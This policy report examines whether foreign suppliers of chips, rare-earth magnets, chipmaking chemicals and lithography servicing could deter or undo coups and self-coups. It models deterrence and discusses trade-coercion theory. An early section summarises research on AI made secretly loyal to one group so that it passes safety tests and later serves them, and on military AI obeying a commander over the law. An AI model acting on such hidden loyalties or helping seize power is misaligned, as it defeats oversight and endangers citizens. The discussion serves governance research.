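# Foreign supply-chain dependence as a check on national power grabs

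## Why a ruler's dependence on foreign suppliers might matter

Foreign supply-chain dependence is a country's reliance on foreign goods and services that domestic producers cannot quickly replace. It carries familiar risks in trade disputes and wars, and it may also affect politics inside a country. Someone who carries out a power grab, meaning an unlawful or unconstitutional seizure or extension of national power, still has to run an army, an administration and an economy. If these use foreign spare parts, chips or cloud computing, foreign firms and governments can refuse to supply them. Whether such refusals could prevent, stop or reverse a power grab is an open question.

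Rulers have always depended on large numbers of people who could refuse to help them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI, loyal to one person or a small group, could do those people's work. A ruler with such systems might need few soldiers or officials but would need a great many chips, and no country makes advanced AI hardware alone.

### Forms of power grab

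The best-known form of power grab is the coup. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who keep a running dataset of coups worldwide, define one as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. In Guinea-Bissau, officers arrested President Umaro Sissoco Embalo on 26 November 2025, days after an election, and suspended the electoral process before the results came out. The next day the army's chief of staff took the oath as leader for one year, according to Vanguard's *G/Bissau military appoints general as strongman following coup* (2025).

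In a self-coup, the sitting leader moves suddenly against the institutions that limit him. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 incidents that did not fully meet its criteria. In a recent example, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which his opponents controlled. Enough lawmakers got through the military blockade to vote the decree down about six hours after it began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). A Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026. The court reasoned that martial law gives a president no authority to paralyse a constitutional body, and that using troops to try it is insurrection, according to Koo's *Yoon Sentenced to Life in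 Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*. Yoon's lawyers called the verdict a foregone conclusion. That July, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in a separate case, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

A leader can also reach the same end slowly, by removing checks one at a time, often with some legal cover. In an interview with Filan (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought and lead author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, called Venezuela the best case study. The country had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Davidson says leaders usually fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists, then change the law to move power to the executive. He calls both the sudden and the slow version an "executive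 coup". The dataset article *Incumbent takeovers* also treats them together, and lists 495 such events by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019.

The form a power grab takes has practical consequences for a foreign supplier. A coup happens on a specific date and replaces the customer with someone who has no legal claim to office. After a self-coup, the customer is still the same government. When a ruler removes checks gradually, there may be no single day on which a supplier could say that a power grab had occurred.

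### Why rulers have needed other people

An order to surround a parliament has no effect unless soldiers carry it out. Davidson and colleagues argue more generally that even dictators share power with the people they rely on, because armed force requires personnel, government requires civil servants, and economic output requires a broad workforce.

A coup can need very few active participants. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to figures Davidson and colleagues take from the political scientist Erica De Bruin. Plotters need everyone else to do nothing. In the interview with Filan, Davidson bases this point on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each tries to join the winning side, judging which side that is by what the others seem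 to be doing. Plotters therefore capture the radio station, occupy well-known buildings and announce that the army is behind them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it becomes true. Some plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has already agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

Because a power grab's success depends on these expectations, visible refusal can make it fail. When soldiers in Benin announced on television that they had removed President Patrice Talon, the foreign minister replied that large parts of the army and national guard were still loyal and in control, according to TRT World's *Soldiers in Benin announce power grab, removing President Talon*. Refusal can also come after a power grab has succeeded. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society had stopped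 cooperating with it.

When some of a ruler's own soldiers refuse to support him, a foreign partner can supply some of the missing force. In August 2026 young soldiers mutinied against Niger's military junta and took officers hostage at an air base in the capital. The presidential guard stayed with the junta, and Russia's Africa Corps, a military force stationed in the country, gave it air and ground support, analysts and diplomats told AP (2026). The capital appeared calm the next day, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026). Foreign dependence therefore does not always work against a ruler who took power by force.

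### What loyal AI would change

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation. Leaders could replace soldiers and staff with AI systems that openly obey only them. Someone inside an AI company or a government could make a system secretly loyal to one person or group, so that it passes its safety tests and later acts on their behalf. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, and use it against their rivals.

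Military automation is the clearest case. Mature democracies rarely see military coups, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Robots that put a commander's orders above the law would remove that safeguard. Davidson told Filan that a plotter might need only 10% of the systems to obey him if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is Singh's mechanism, with programmed inaction in place of fear and uncertainty. After a seizure of power, AI could keep offices and factories running through strikes, which would weaken the kind of pressure that brought down the government in Ghana. It could eventually let the ruler do without his own allies as well.

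As Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, the argument depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields, well beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025. Some routes also require wide deployment in armies and ministries. At the time, the heads of several AI companies expected such systems within years, while a 2023 survey of researchers gave median dates between 2047 and 2116, depending on the definition. Developers might also succeed in training AI to refuse unlawful orders, which Davidson and colleagues propose as a remedy. Their other proposals include audits for secret loyalties and a rule that armies buy AI from several providers. Most of these remedies rely on institutions inside the country, which a ruler who is already dismantling institutions may dismantle as well, and this is one reason to consider checks outside his control.

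### The dependence that remains

The arithmetic in *AI-Enabled Coups* shows how closely a loyal AI workforce depends on hardware. Write *C* for the computing power available, in operations per second, and *b* for the computing power that does the work of one human brain. The number of human-equivalent workers is then

*N* = *C* / *b*.

For *C*, Davidson and colleagues use an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030, equivalent to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Estimates of *b* run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, which gives between 1 million and 10 billion workers. That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but at any given level of software, a ruler with a tenth of the chips has a tenth of the workforce. Better software lowers *b*, so the workforce can grow even if the stock of chips does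 not.

Those chips come from a supply network that crosses many borders. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) describes how a typical AI processor is made. An American firm designs the chip, Taiwanese and Korean firms make the processor and its memory, and the most advanced factories need Dutch machines. Citing the OECD, he reports that five economies account for about three-quarters of the value added in semiconductors. He calls the result "asymmetric interdependence", meaning that every country relies on others, but some much more than the rest. Many simply import finished AI models and cloud services.

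Sanctions are penalties that one or more states impose on a country, firm or person, usually by restricting trade, finance or travel, to punish conduct or change it. Export controls are rules by which a government forbids the sale of particular goods, software or know-how to particular buyers, or requires a licence for it. They often stay in place for years and are meant to limit what a buyer could do with the goods, regardless of its ruler's recent conduct. Either can lead to a cut-off, in which a supplier refuses to deliver goods, spare parts, servicing or digital services. A firm can also cut off a buyer without a government order.

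Leverage is the ability to change what a government does by threatening or imposing a loss on it. It should be greatest at a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with one or very few suppliers and no quick substitute. The Dutch company ASML holds one because it is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns. Market share alone is a poor guide to leverage. Marciniak also considers the cost of switching, the time a factory needs to approve a new input, the size of inventories and the time it takes to build new capacity.

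A foreign supplier's refusal is only partly like a soldier's. The ruler cannot arrest the supplier or replace its management with loyalists. But a supplier's refusal takes effect more slowly than a soldier's, because chips already delivered keep working. Suppliers also have their own commercial or strategic reasons for acting, and the freedom of another country's citizens may rank low among them.

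### Before, during and after a seizure

Foreign suppliers might matter even before a power grab begins, by deterring the attempt. A plotter who expects a cut-off may decide that the country is not worth seizing without those supplies. No shipment has to stop for this to work, but the plotter has to believe that suppliers would impose a cut-off and maintain it long enough to hurt. Supplier resolve, the probability that they would do so, is hard for anyone to judge in advance. If Singh is right that officers back whoever looks likely to last, a shared belief that a new regime would soon run short could also make it harder for the plotter to recruit them. This effect would probably be weaker for a plotter who relies on machines and so needs fewer recruits. Deterrence is also hard to study, since datasets don't record coups that nobody attempted.

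Once an attempt is under way, suppliers would have little time to help defeat it. Yoon's decree lasted six hours and the unrest in Niger about a day. Guinea-Bissau had a new leader the day after the shooting, and even Powell and Thyne's threshold for success is only a week. Withholding next month's chips cannot affect events this short. A supplier could in principle immediately stop a service that runs on its own computers, but this would help only if the plotters relied on the service and someone abroad could make the decision within hours.

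A supply cut-off puts slower pressure on a ruler who has already taken power. Its effect depends on how long he can carry on with installed equipment and stored supplies (stock time) and how long it takes to make the missing input at home or find it elsewhere (replacement time). If replacement time is shorter than stock time, the cut-off does little more than cost him money.

Some evidence suggests that outside resources affect what happens after a seizure of power. Goldsmith finds that more international economic aid after a self-coup tends to go with a lower chance of competitive elections, but he does not find this pattern after ordinary coups. He presents the analysis as illustrative, and giving aid is different from withholding a product.

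Davidson and colleagues note that if coup leaders controlled only one state, outside actors could prevent them from making their rule permanent. But they warn that the new rulers of a country that leads the world in AI might gain effective control over everyone else, presumably including the suppliers.

### Restraint or autarky

One expectation is that dependence on foreign suppliers restrains rulers, who will avoid acts that could provoke a cut-off and will give way if one comes. The competing expectation is that dependence leads to autarky, which means producing at home what a country once imported, either across the whole economy or in chosen sectors. On this view, a ruler responds to the threat of a cut-off by trying to escape the dependence. He stockpiles, subsidises domestic factories and looks for other suppliers, and he starts sooner if foreigners threaten him more openly.

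According to Marciniak, a cut-off hurts at first because nobody can approve new suppliers or processes quickly, but over time it encourages stockpiling, substitution, domestic research and parallel industries. He notes that the United States, the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have all supported new chip capacity. Most of these are democracies, so building domestic supply does not necessarily mean a government is preparing a power grab. It may only want protection against shortages or a hostile neighbour. But the factories would be just as useful to a later usurper, whatever the reason for building them.

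Such a ruler may also not need full autarky. One willing foreign seller could be enough, with a modest stockpile to last until that seller delivers. The two expectations still predict different behaviour. If the restraint expectation is right, some rulers should hold back or retreat while their stocks are still running down. If the autarky expectation is right, they should stay in office while domestic output, or trade with new partners, fills the gap.

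## What theory says about turning dependence into restraint

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote the founding account of how trade becomes political power, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). As Akimitsu (2026) summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a large state steers trade towards smaller partners and then exploits the dependence this creates. Nazi Germany did this to its eastern European neighbours in the 1930s.

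A country gains this power when its trading partner depends on the trade more than it does. Suppose a small country sends 40% of its exports to a large neighbour, and this makes up 2% of the neighbour's total trade. Ending the trade would cause a crisis in the small country but only minor disruption in the large one. Both governments know this, so the large one can ask for favours without interrupting trade.

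Trade shares can mislead, however. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) points out that for Hirschman, a country's dependence on a trading partner was a matter of how well it could find other suppliers and customers if the relationship ended. Yet he and nearly everyone after him measured dependence by observed trade flows. Two countries may each buy 80% of their chips from one seller, but if one could switch within a month and the other would need six years, only the second is dependent in Hirschman's sense.

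Most inputs to AI are a small part of the finished product's cost, so Akimitsu calculates that a higher price for one of them would barely change that cost. The danger for the buyer is losing the input altogether. A ruler who has just seized a country would probably pay double for chips willingly, so a supplier who wanted to restrain him would have to stop selling them.

### Control of network hubs

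Hirschman analysed pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, analyse networks, such as those that carry payments, data and components around the world. They argue that these networks tend to develop a few highly connected hubs. A bank joining a payment-messaging service will choose the one that other banks already use, which makes that service more attractive to the next bank. Large hubs also benefit from economies of scale and learn more from their many connections. Businesses built these systems for efficiency, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it for other purposes.

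One use is to deny access, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Another is to watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few observers could see everyone. Both could matter in a power grab. A government that sees payments and orders might notice another country's ruler buying far more chips than the country needs, well before he sends soldiers to parliament.

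A hub gives its home government leverage only if that government has laws and agencies that can compel the hub's owner to act, and sometimes only if its allies agree. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States and its allies could jointly exclude a country from financial messaging. Washington could also oblige internet hub companies to hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut off other states. A government that wanted to stop cloud services or chip deliveries after a coup would face the same question of whether it could legally compel the companies involved.

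Farrell and Newman's theory exempts commodities that have many sellers and need no shared infrastructure. Buying through several channels is therefore a defence, but *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) notes that it costs money because concentration is usually efficient. A government that wants this protection has to pay for capacity it may never need.

Scholars disagree about how long the advantage lasts. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected such imbalances to shrink as other hubs grew. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves and resist challengers over the short to medium term, but accept that networks may change in the longer run. The answer affects how long a usurper would need to replace foreign suppliers.

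Hubs are also mostly in the advanced industrial economies, above all the United States. Someone who seized power in that country would gain the government's authority over American hubs. He would still need foreign machines and components, but could answer a threat from their makers with threats of his own.

### Whose loss counts

Selectorate theory focuses on the ruler's need to stay in office rather than on losses to the country as a whole. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They call everyone with some part in choosing the ruler the selectorate, and the people whose support the ruler actually needs the winning coalition. The coalition is a large share of the voters in a democracy, but may be a few hundred officers in a military regime.

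A national loss that could bring down an elected president could leave a junta in power, because a ruler with a small coalition can keep it loyal through private rewards such as money, posts and import licences. Suppose a supply cut-off costs a country $10 billion a year, and the ruler depends on 1,000 people who each lose $100,000. He can compensate all of them for $100 million. If he instead needed the support of ten million voters who had each lost $1,000, compensating them would cost the full $10 billion.

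Sanctions have repeatedly failed to hurt the people with political power. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) cites research showing that sanctions on white-ruled Rhodesia reduced black families' incomes while white incomes rose. In Serbia, Slobodan Milosevic used a United Nations embargo to reward friendly businesses with scarce goods and punish political rivals. Sanctions can also help a ruler by weakening exporters, who want him to give in, and enriching firms that make substitutes for imports. In contrast, the sanctions on Idi Amin's Uganda became more effective when Britain stopped exporting luxuries to it, because the army elite relied on the "whiskey runs" that delivered them.

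Loyal AI would shrink the coalition a ruler needs, perhaps to a handful of people, so shortages among the population would matter even less to him. But a shortage of chips would reduce his own means of control, and he could not offset it with bribes.

### Why threatened governments resist

Drezner's main argument is about how the sender (the government that threatens a loss) and the target (the government that faces it) expect to get along in future. He opens with two cases in which the more damaging sanctions achieved less. In 1990 the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait. Nearly every trading partner cooperated, and Iraq lost the equivalent of about half its pre-war national product, but Saddam Hussein gave up no territory until an army drove him out. A year later the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it building new settlements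 in the occupied territories. The United States acted alone, and the costs were far smaller. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the 1992 election, and his successor agreed to a freeze.

Drezner attributes the difference to how a concession would affect later disputes. A government that gives way to an adversary loses the point at issue and looks weak, and the adversary may use both against it later. Governments therefore resist adversaries even when resisting does them harm. A government that gives way to an ally has less to fear, so it can weigh the immediate gains and losses. Expected conflict makes the sender, by contrast, more willing to threaten an adversary, because it minds a damaging stalemate less.

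| | Little future conflict expected | Much future conflict expected |
|---|---|---|
| Target would lose far more than sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Target would lose only slightly more than sender | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

This is discouraging for suppliers that want to prevent a power grab. They would have the best chance of restraining a friendly ruler, but they would be reluctant to threaten him unless he stood to lose far more than they did. They would threaten a hostile ruler more readily but win smaller concessions. Seizing power may itself turn a friendly ruler into a hostile one, since a new dictator can expect years of quarrels with democratic suppliers.

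Drezner's two cases differ in other ways that matter here. Israel's concession came through an election, but a usurper may have abolished elections or learned to control them. The demand for a freeze on new building was also modest. A demand that a ruler give up office threatens everything he has gained, so even a friendly ruler would probably resist it harder than Shamir's successor resisted the freeze.

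### Countries that reduce their dependence in advance

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models governments that anticipate coercion and prepare for it. The model has one dominant country, the hegemon, and many others whose banks can use either the hegemon's payment service or one at home. The hegemon's service works better the more banks use it worldwide, while each home service works better the more local banks use it.

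Events unfold in a fixed order. Each government first sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own banks, and cannot change them later. The hegemon then makes every foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it offer: pay us and change what you buy, or lose our service. Finally, the banks do business. Write *V*ᵢₙ for a bank's profit with the hegemon's service, *V*ₒᵤₜ for its profit without it, and *P* for the payment. The bank accepts if

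*V*ᵢₙ − *P* ≥ *V*ₒᵤₜ.

The hegemon therefore demands *P* = *V*ᵢₙ − *V*ₒᵤₜ, the most the bank will accept. If the bank's profit is 100 with the better service and 60 without it, the bank pays 40 and keeps 60, so it gains nothing from using the service.

In fact it may have lost something, because each bank that uses the hegemon's service leaves fewer local banks on the home service, which makes that service a little worse. If *V*ₒᵤₜ falls from 60 to 50, the hegemon can take 50 and the bank keeps only 50. A government that foresees this will subsidise the home service and keep its banks off the foreign one entirely. When every government does so, the hegemon loses all its power, and every country is worse off than if the hegemon had never been able to coerce anyone.

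This is the strongest form of the autarky expectation, and it depends on several assumptions. The most important is that the hegemon takes the whole gain from trade. If it left its customers a share, they would have a reason to stay. Clayton and colleagues also allow only one hegemon, so no rival can make a better offer. They assume that nobody can build a financial system after losing access, at least in the medium run, so governments must act early. They also assume that the hegemon loses nothing by making threats, because it aims each one at a single firm too small to affect its sales. A supplier who cuts off a whole country does lose sales. Clayton and colleagues call complete separation an extreme outcome, and in their more general model governments only tend to move away from what the hegemon controls.

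They also show how a hegemon can keep its customers. If it commits in advance to taking only a tenth of *V*ᵢₙ, the bank in the example pays 10 and keeps 90, which is more than the 60 it could earn alone. The bank's government then allows it to use the foreign service. By giving up some coercion, the hegemon preserves its power and earns more than it would after a complete break.

The hegemon in Clayton and colleagues' model pressures every country, however it behaves. By contrast, a supplier that threatened only governments that took or kept power unlawfully would give other governments little reason to leave. If the same supplier also threatened to cut off chips to win tariff disputes, democracies would start building alternatives, and any later usurper would inherit them.

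A modest second source of supply can remove much of the threat of a cutoff, because a supplier's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control. Clayton and colleagues stress the difference between controlling 85% and 95% of an input. In a standard production function with an elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily buyers can switch) of 3, losing suppliers that account for 85% of a buyer's spending on an input multiplies its unit cost by about 2.6. Losing 95% multiplies it by about 4.5. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) reaches a compatible result using a model in which a government faces one rival that can threaten a trade crisis. The government sets a supply-security target in advance, and a suitable target prevents coercion while restricting trade as little as possible. A ruler preparing a power grab could likewise aim for just enough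 independence to resist foreign pressure.

The sender must also decide whom to threaten. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger note that Washington could block sales of advanced lithography machines to China by pressing either the manufacturer ASML or the Dutch government. Firms can be easier to coerce because each considers only its own losses and ignores that dropping a technology makes it less useful to other firms. A government takes those wider losses into account and bargains harder, but it can also change the behaviour of firms the sender has no leverage over. Foreign suppliers could press local data-centre operators to stop serving a usurper, though only the people in control of the state could reverse the power grab. The comparison also assumes that the government does nothing beforehand to protect its firms, which Clayton and colleagues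 concede is "not innocuous", and a usurper probably would protect them.

### A simple model of deterrence

The following formula is this report's own illustration of how these ideas fit together. A ruler is deciding whether to seize power. He knows that, with probability *q*, suppliers will cut him off until he finds a replacement. His stocks last until time *s*, so he loses nothing before then. From *s* until he finds a replacement at time *T*, he loses *L* a year. Following selectorate theory, *L* includes only losses to him and the supporters he needs.

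He also cares less about distant losses than near ones, at a discount rate *r*. Adding up the discounted losses between *s* and *T* gives

expected loss = *q* · *L* · (e^(−*rs*) − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*.

The cut-off deters him only if his expected loss exceeds *G*, his gain from seizing power, in the same units. If *T* is no later than *s*, he never runs short, so the expected loss is zero.

This example uses *L* = 10 a year, *r* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5. The numbers are arbitrary and are meant only to show how the result changes.

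| Situation | *s* (years) | *T* (years) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow replacement | 1 | 6 | 17.8 |
| Fast replacement | 1 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Slow replacement, larger stockpile | 3 | 6 | 9.6 |
| Stocks last until replacement | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| No replacement, ever | 1 | ∞ | 45.2 |

Suppose the ruler's gain is worth 10. With one year of stock and six years to a replacement, the threat deters him, and would do so for any *q* above about 0.28. If he can find a replacement in two years, he would lose only 8.6 even if a cut-off were certain, so he goes ahead however determined the suppliers are.

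Impatience also weakens the threat, so a desperate ruler is hard to deter with shortages that begin next year. If *r* is 0.5, as it might be for someone who fears losing everything within a year or two, the expected loss in the slow-replacement case falls from 17.8 to about 5.6.

The ruler can change his stock (*s*) and the replacement time (*T*) before he acts. In the slow-replacement case, one more year of stock reduces his expected loss by 4.3, and getting a replacement one year sooner reduces it by 2.9. Extra stock helps more because it covers the earliest shortages, which he discounts least. Stockpiling is also quicker than building factories. But some goods deteriorate or become outdated, and a service that runs on someone else's computers cannot be stored.

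Substitution takes longer but can achieve more. *T* starts at the cut-off, so every year of earlier work on a domestic factory shortens it. A quiet agreement with a third country willing to sell what others withhold also shortens it. In the example, cutting *T* from six years to two lowers the expected loss by 13.5. With a gain of 10, the ruler would still benefit overall if these preparations cost him personally less than 5.7. Taxpayers may well bear most of the cost, particularly if he presents the programme as protection against foreign blackmail, which is partly true.

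Suppliers might respond by rationing deliveries to keep *s* short, or by designing products that need regular servicing. But restrictions on every customer would also encourage lawful governments to look for other suppliers, as in Clayton and colleagues' model, and this would shorten *T*.

The formula leaves out that a real loss might start small, as a few parts fail, and shrink gradually as substitutes arrive. It also treats *q* and *T* as independent, though suppliers who could maintain a cut-off for two years might not maintain it for six. Very long replacement times would then deter less than the table suggests.

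### Making threats and promises believable

A supplier that threatens to cut off a usurper has a commitment problem, because it may later prefer not to carry out the threat. Once the power grab has succeeded, a cut-off costs the supplier sales and may not reverse anything. A plotter can work this out beforehand and set *q* low. He also knows that the supplier may be bluffing. Drezner explains that a sender whose resolve the target cannot observe has a strong incentive to bluff, since the target may give in before the sender has to act.

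Drezner describes a standard remedy from research on signalling, in which the sender takes a step that a bluffer would find too expensive. A supplier might halt a profitable delivery at the first sign of a plot, or support a law that automatically stops exports after a coup. When several countries make the same product, each also gains by selling it quietly while the others abstain. The political scientist Lisa Martin argues that a major power can help overcome this problem by imposing sanctions that are costly to itself, which persuades potential partners that it is serious.

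Even a completely believable threat is not enough. The ruler must also believe that suppliers will keep supplying him if he stays within the law, and that they will restore supply if he backs down. This is a second commitment problem, and it fits easily into the formula. Let *q*₀ be the probability that suppliers cut him off even if he behaves. Seizing power then raises his risk only from *q*₀ to *q*, so the loss that deters him is

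(*q* − *q*₀) · *L* · (e^(−*rs*) − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*.

A ruler who expects to be punished whatever he does has little reason to hold back. With *q* = 0.5 and *q*₀ = 0.3, the figure for slow replacement drops from 17.8 to 7.1, which no longer exceeds a gain of 10.

After seeing how Iraq was sanctioned, another ruler could reasonably conclude that demands might grow after he complied. The sanctions were imposed in response to the occupation of Kuwait, but in April 1991, after the war, the Security Council decided to keep them until Iraq revealed its weapons programmes, recognised the border and paid reparations. According to Drezner, the coalition also wanted Saddam Hussein removed, though it did not say so. Nobody knows whether an earlier withdrawal would have brought sanctions relief, because Iraq left Kuwait only under military force.

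A supplier can reduce this doubt by limiting its own future choices. Clayton and colleagues suggest that powerful countries have used international organisations, such as the World Trade Organization, to do this. For power grabs, a supplier might publish in advance what would trigger a cut-off and what would end it, and let an outside body judge whether the conditions had been met. Such a rule would be easier to write for a coup than for the gradual removal of checks on power, where it may also be unclear when the damage has been undone.

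The promise to restore supply matters most to a leader who can back down and keep his job, such as an elected president who withdraws an unlawful decree in time. For many usurpers, backing down means losing office and possibly going to prison, as it did for Yoon in South Korea, so renewed deliveries would benefit their successors instead. To persuade these usurpers to leave, foreign governments would have to offer them something personal, such as safe exile, and the usurpers would have to believe that promise too.

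## What would run out after a cut-off, and how soon

The stock times in the deterrence example were arbitrary. Real ones range from zero, for a service that runs on a foreign company's computers, to decades, for the magnet in an electric motor.

How soon a cut-off reduces a ruler's capacity depends largely on whether he needs the lost input to keep existing equipment running or only to add more. A data centre needs electricity, cooling, repairs and spare parts all the time, but it needs new chips only to grow or to replace dead ones. A chip factory uses up chemicals every day and cannot go long without servicing, but it needs new machines only to make more chips or better ones. A ruler cut off from supplies that his equipment uses up will lose capacity once his stocks run out, while one cut off only from the means to expand will lose capacity only as his existing equipment breaks.

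What would run out also depends on which factories the country has. A country with no chip factories doesn't need chipmaking chemicals, but it has to import every chip.

### Minerals and magnets

An AI chip starts as quartz, which smelters turn into silicon metal. China produces 87% of silicon metal, according to Akimitsu's July 2026 figures. Chips need much purer silicon, and the World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* says critical capacity for making it is in the United States, Germany and Japan. Five companies make 90% of the wafers, the thin discs on which factories print chips.

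China controls a larger share of the supply of some minor metals. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) puts China's share of germanium at about 79%. Germanium is used in the glass fibres that carry data, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary server rack. China began licensing exports of both metals in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. A germanium shortage would slow the construction of new data centres, but cables already installed don't consume any.

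Rare earths are metals that occur together in ore and are hard to separate. Miners dig up the ore, refiners separate the metals, and magnet-makers combine some of them with iron and boron. China does 69% of the mining and 90% of the refining, according to Akimitsu. Goujon and colleagues describe China as completely dominant in magnet-making as well, but give no percentage.

China's control may be strongest over two metals, dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets stay strong when hot. Nearly all of the strongest magnets contain one or the other, and China refines almost the entire supply. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to trade any magnet, or product containing one, with as little as 0.1% Chinese dysprosium or terbium in it. It then delayed the rule for a year under a trade truce with the United States. Goujon and colleagues doubt that China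 could enforce such a rule everywhere, but think a few well-chosen refusals might be enough.

A ruler who wanted to replace soldiers and police with machines would need many of these magnets. Robots use them in their joint motors, and drones in their propeller motors. Chip factories need them too, because the machines that print circuits onto wafers use magnetic motors to position each wafer.

Magnets hardly wear out, so if China stopped selling them, the ruler's existing robots and drones would keep working, but he could not build more. How long his force lasted would depend on how he used it. A robot that patrols a warehouse might run for many years, while drones that chase protesters will crash or get shot down. The batteries also age, and China dominates battery production too.

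### Photoresists, gases and acids

To print a chip, a factory first coats the wafer with photoresist, a liquid that hardens or softens where light hits it. A machine projects a pattern onto the coating. The factory washes away the soft parts, etches the exposed surface with a corrosive chemical, removes the remaining photoresist and starts again with the next layer. Each layer needs fresh photoresist, so a factory that runs out cannot print any more wafers.

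A chip factory also needs gases to fill its lasers and to deposit or etch thin films, and acids to clean the wafers between steps. These must be purer than ordinary industrial grades, because traces of metal or dust can ruin a chip.

The World Economic Forum article says Japan has a near monopoly in speciality chemicals but gives no figure. Goujon and colleagues say photoresist is controlled entirely by the G7+, their term for the United States and its partners, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A Japanese refusal to supply these chemicals would therefore do a lot of damage, and the most if Japan's partners joined in.

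Photoresists are also hard to stockpile. They are reactive mixtures that must be kept cool, and manufacturers usually guarantee them for months rather than years. Gases keep better in sealed cylinders, but very pure acids can slowly be contaminated by their containers. Chipmakers rarely disclose how much they hold, so "several months" is only a rough estimate of how long a factory could keep running. A factory could stretch its stocks by making fewer chips, but only until the photoresist expired. It might also use poorer substitutes and accept more faulty chips.

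### How an EUV machine works

Finer patterns require light with a shorter wavelength. Chipmakers use two main types of advanced lithography machine. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and can make chips down to the generation known as 7-nanometre. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and are used for the 5-nanometre generation and beyond.

EUV light is very hard to make, as Dylan explains in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. The machine releases 50,000 droplets of tin a second, and a laser hits each one twice, heating the tin to about 220,000°C so that it gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of ordinary lenses. Each mirror is made of hundreds of layers only nanometres thick. The mirrors carry the pattern from a mask to the wafer.

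ASML, the only seller of these machines, can't make them alone. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. The light source has more than 450,000 components. Only Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, can build it, using lasers from the German firm Trumpf. One machine costs about $380 million, according to the World Economic Forum article, and ASML makes around 70 a year.

A refusal by any of these companies would stop production of new machines. The ruler's location would matter, though, because someone who seized power in Washington could take over Cymer's factory but not those of Zeiss or Trumpf.

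ASML also stations engineers at its customers' factories. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the light source's nozzle, which nobody has managed to automate and which engineers learn only by doing. A ruler who captured a working EUV machine would still need people who knew how to maintain it.

### Chip machines without servicing

The best evidence on what happens without servicing concerns China, which has never received an EUV machine but has many DUV ones. More than 300 ASML systems operate there, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The MATCH Act, a US bill, would push the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and servicing. By mid-October 2026 neither chamber of Congress had passed it, and a House committee had narrowed it, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*.

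Chip machines continually need calibration, new consumables, software updates and repairs, as TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* explains. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes full-time staff from ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, who work inside the factories and constantly replace parts. The lasers in DUV machines, for instance, eventually wear out.

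*The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (CNAS, December 2025) estimated that China's DUV machines would "significantly degrade" within a year if servicing stopped, but might last 30 years with it. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank, and the article argues for a ban.

The one-year estimate is based on thin evidence. The article cites one unnamed expert, who says that ASML has to maintain its machines about every six months. A machine that missed two services in a year might still work, and the maintenance schedule doesn't show how many good chips it would produce.

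Other estimates are similar but no better supported. IO+ says that yields, the share of chips that work, would fall within 12 to 18 months, and ChinaTalk reports that "some experts" expect the machines to be inoperable within a year. None of these sources explains its figures, and they may all be repeating the same industry opinion. Goujon and colleagues agree that the machines would degrade and eventually fail, but don't say when.

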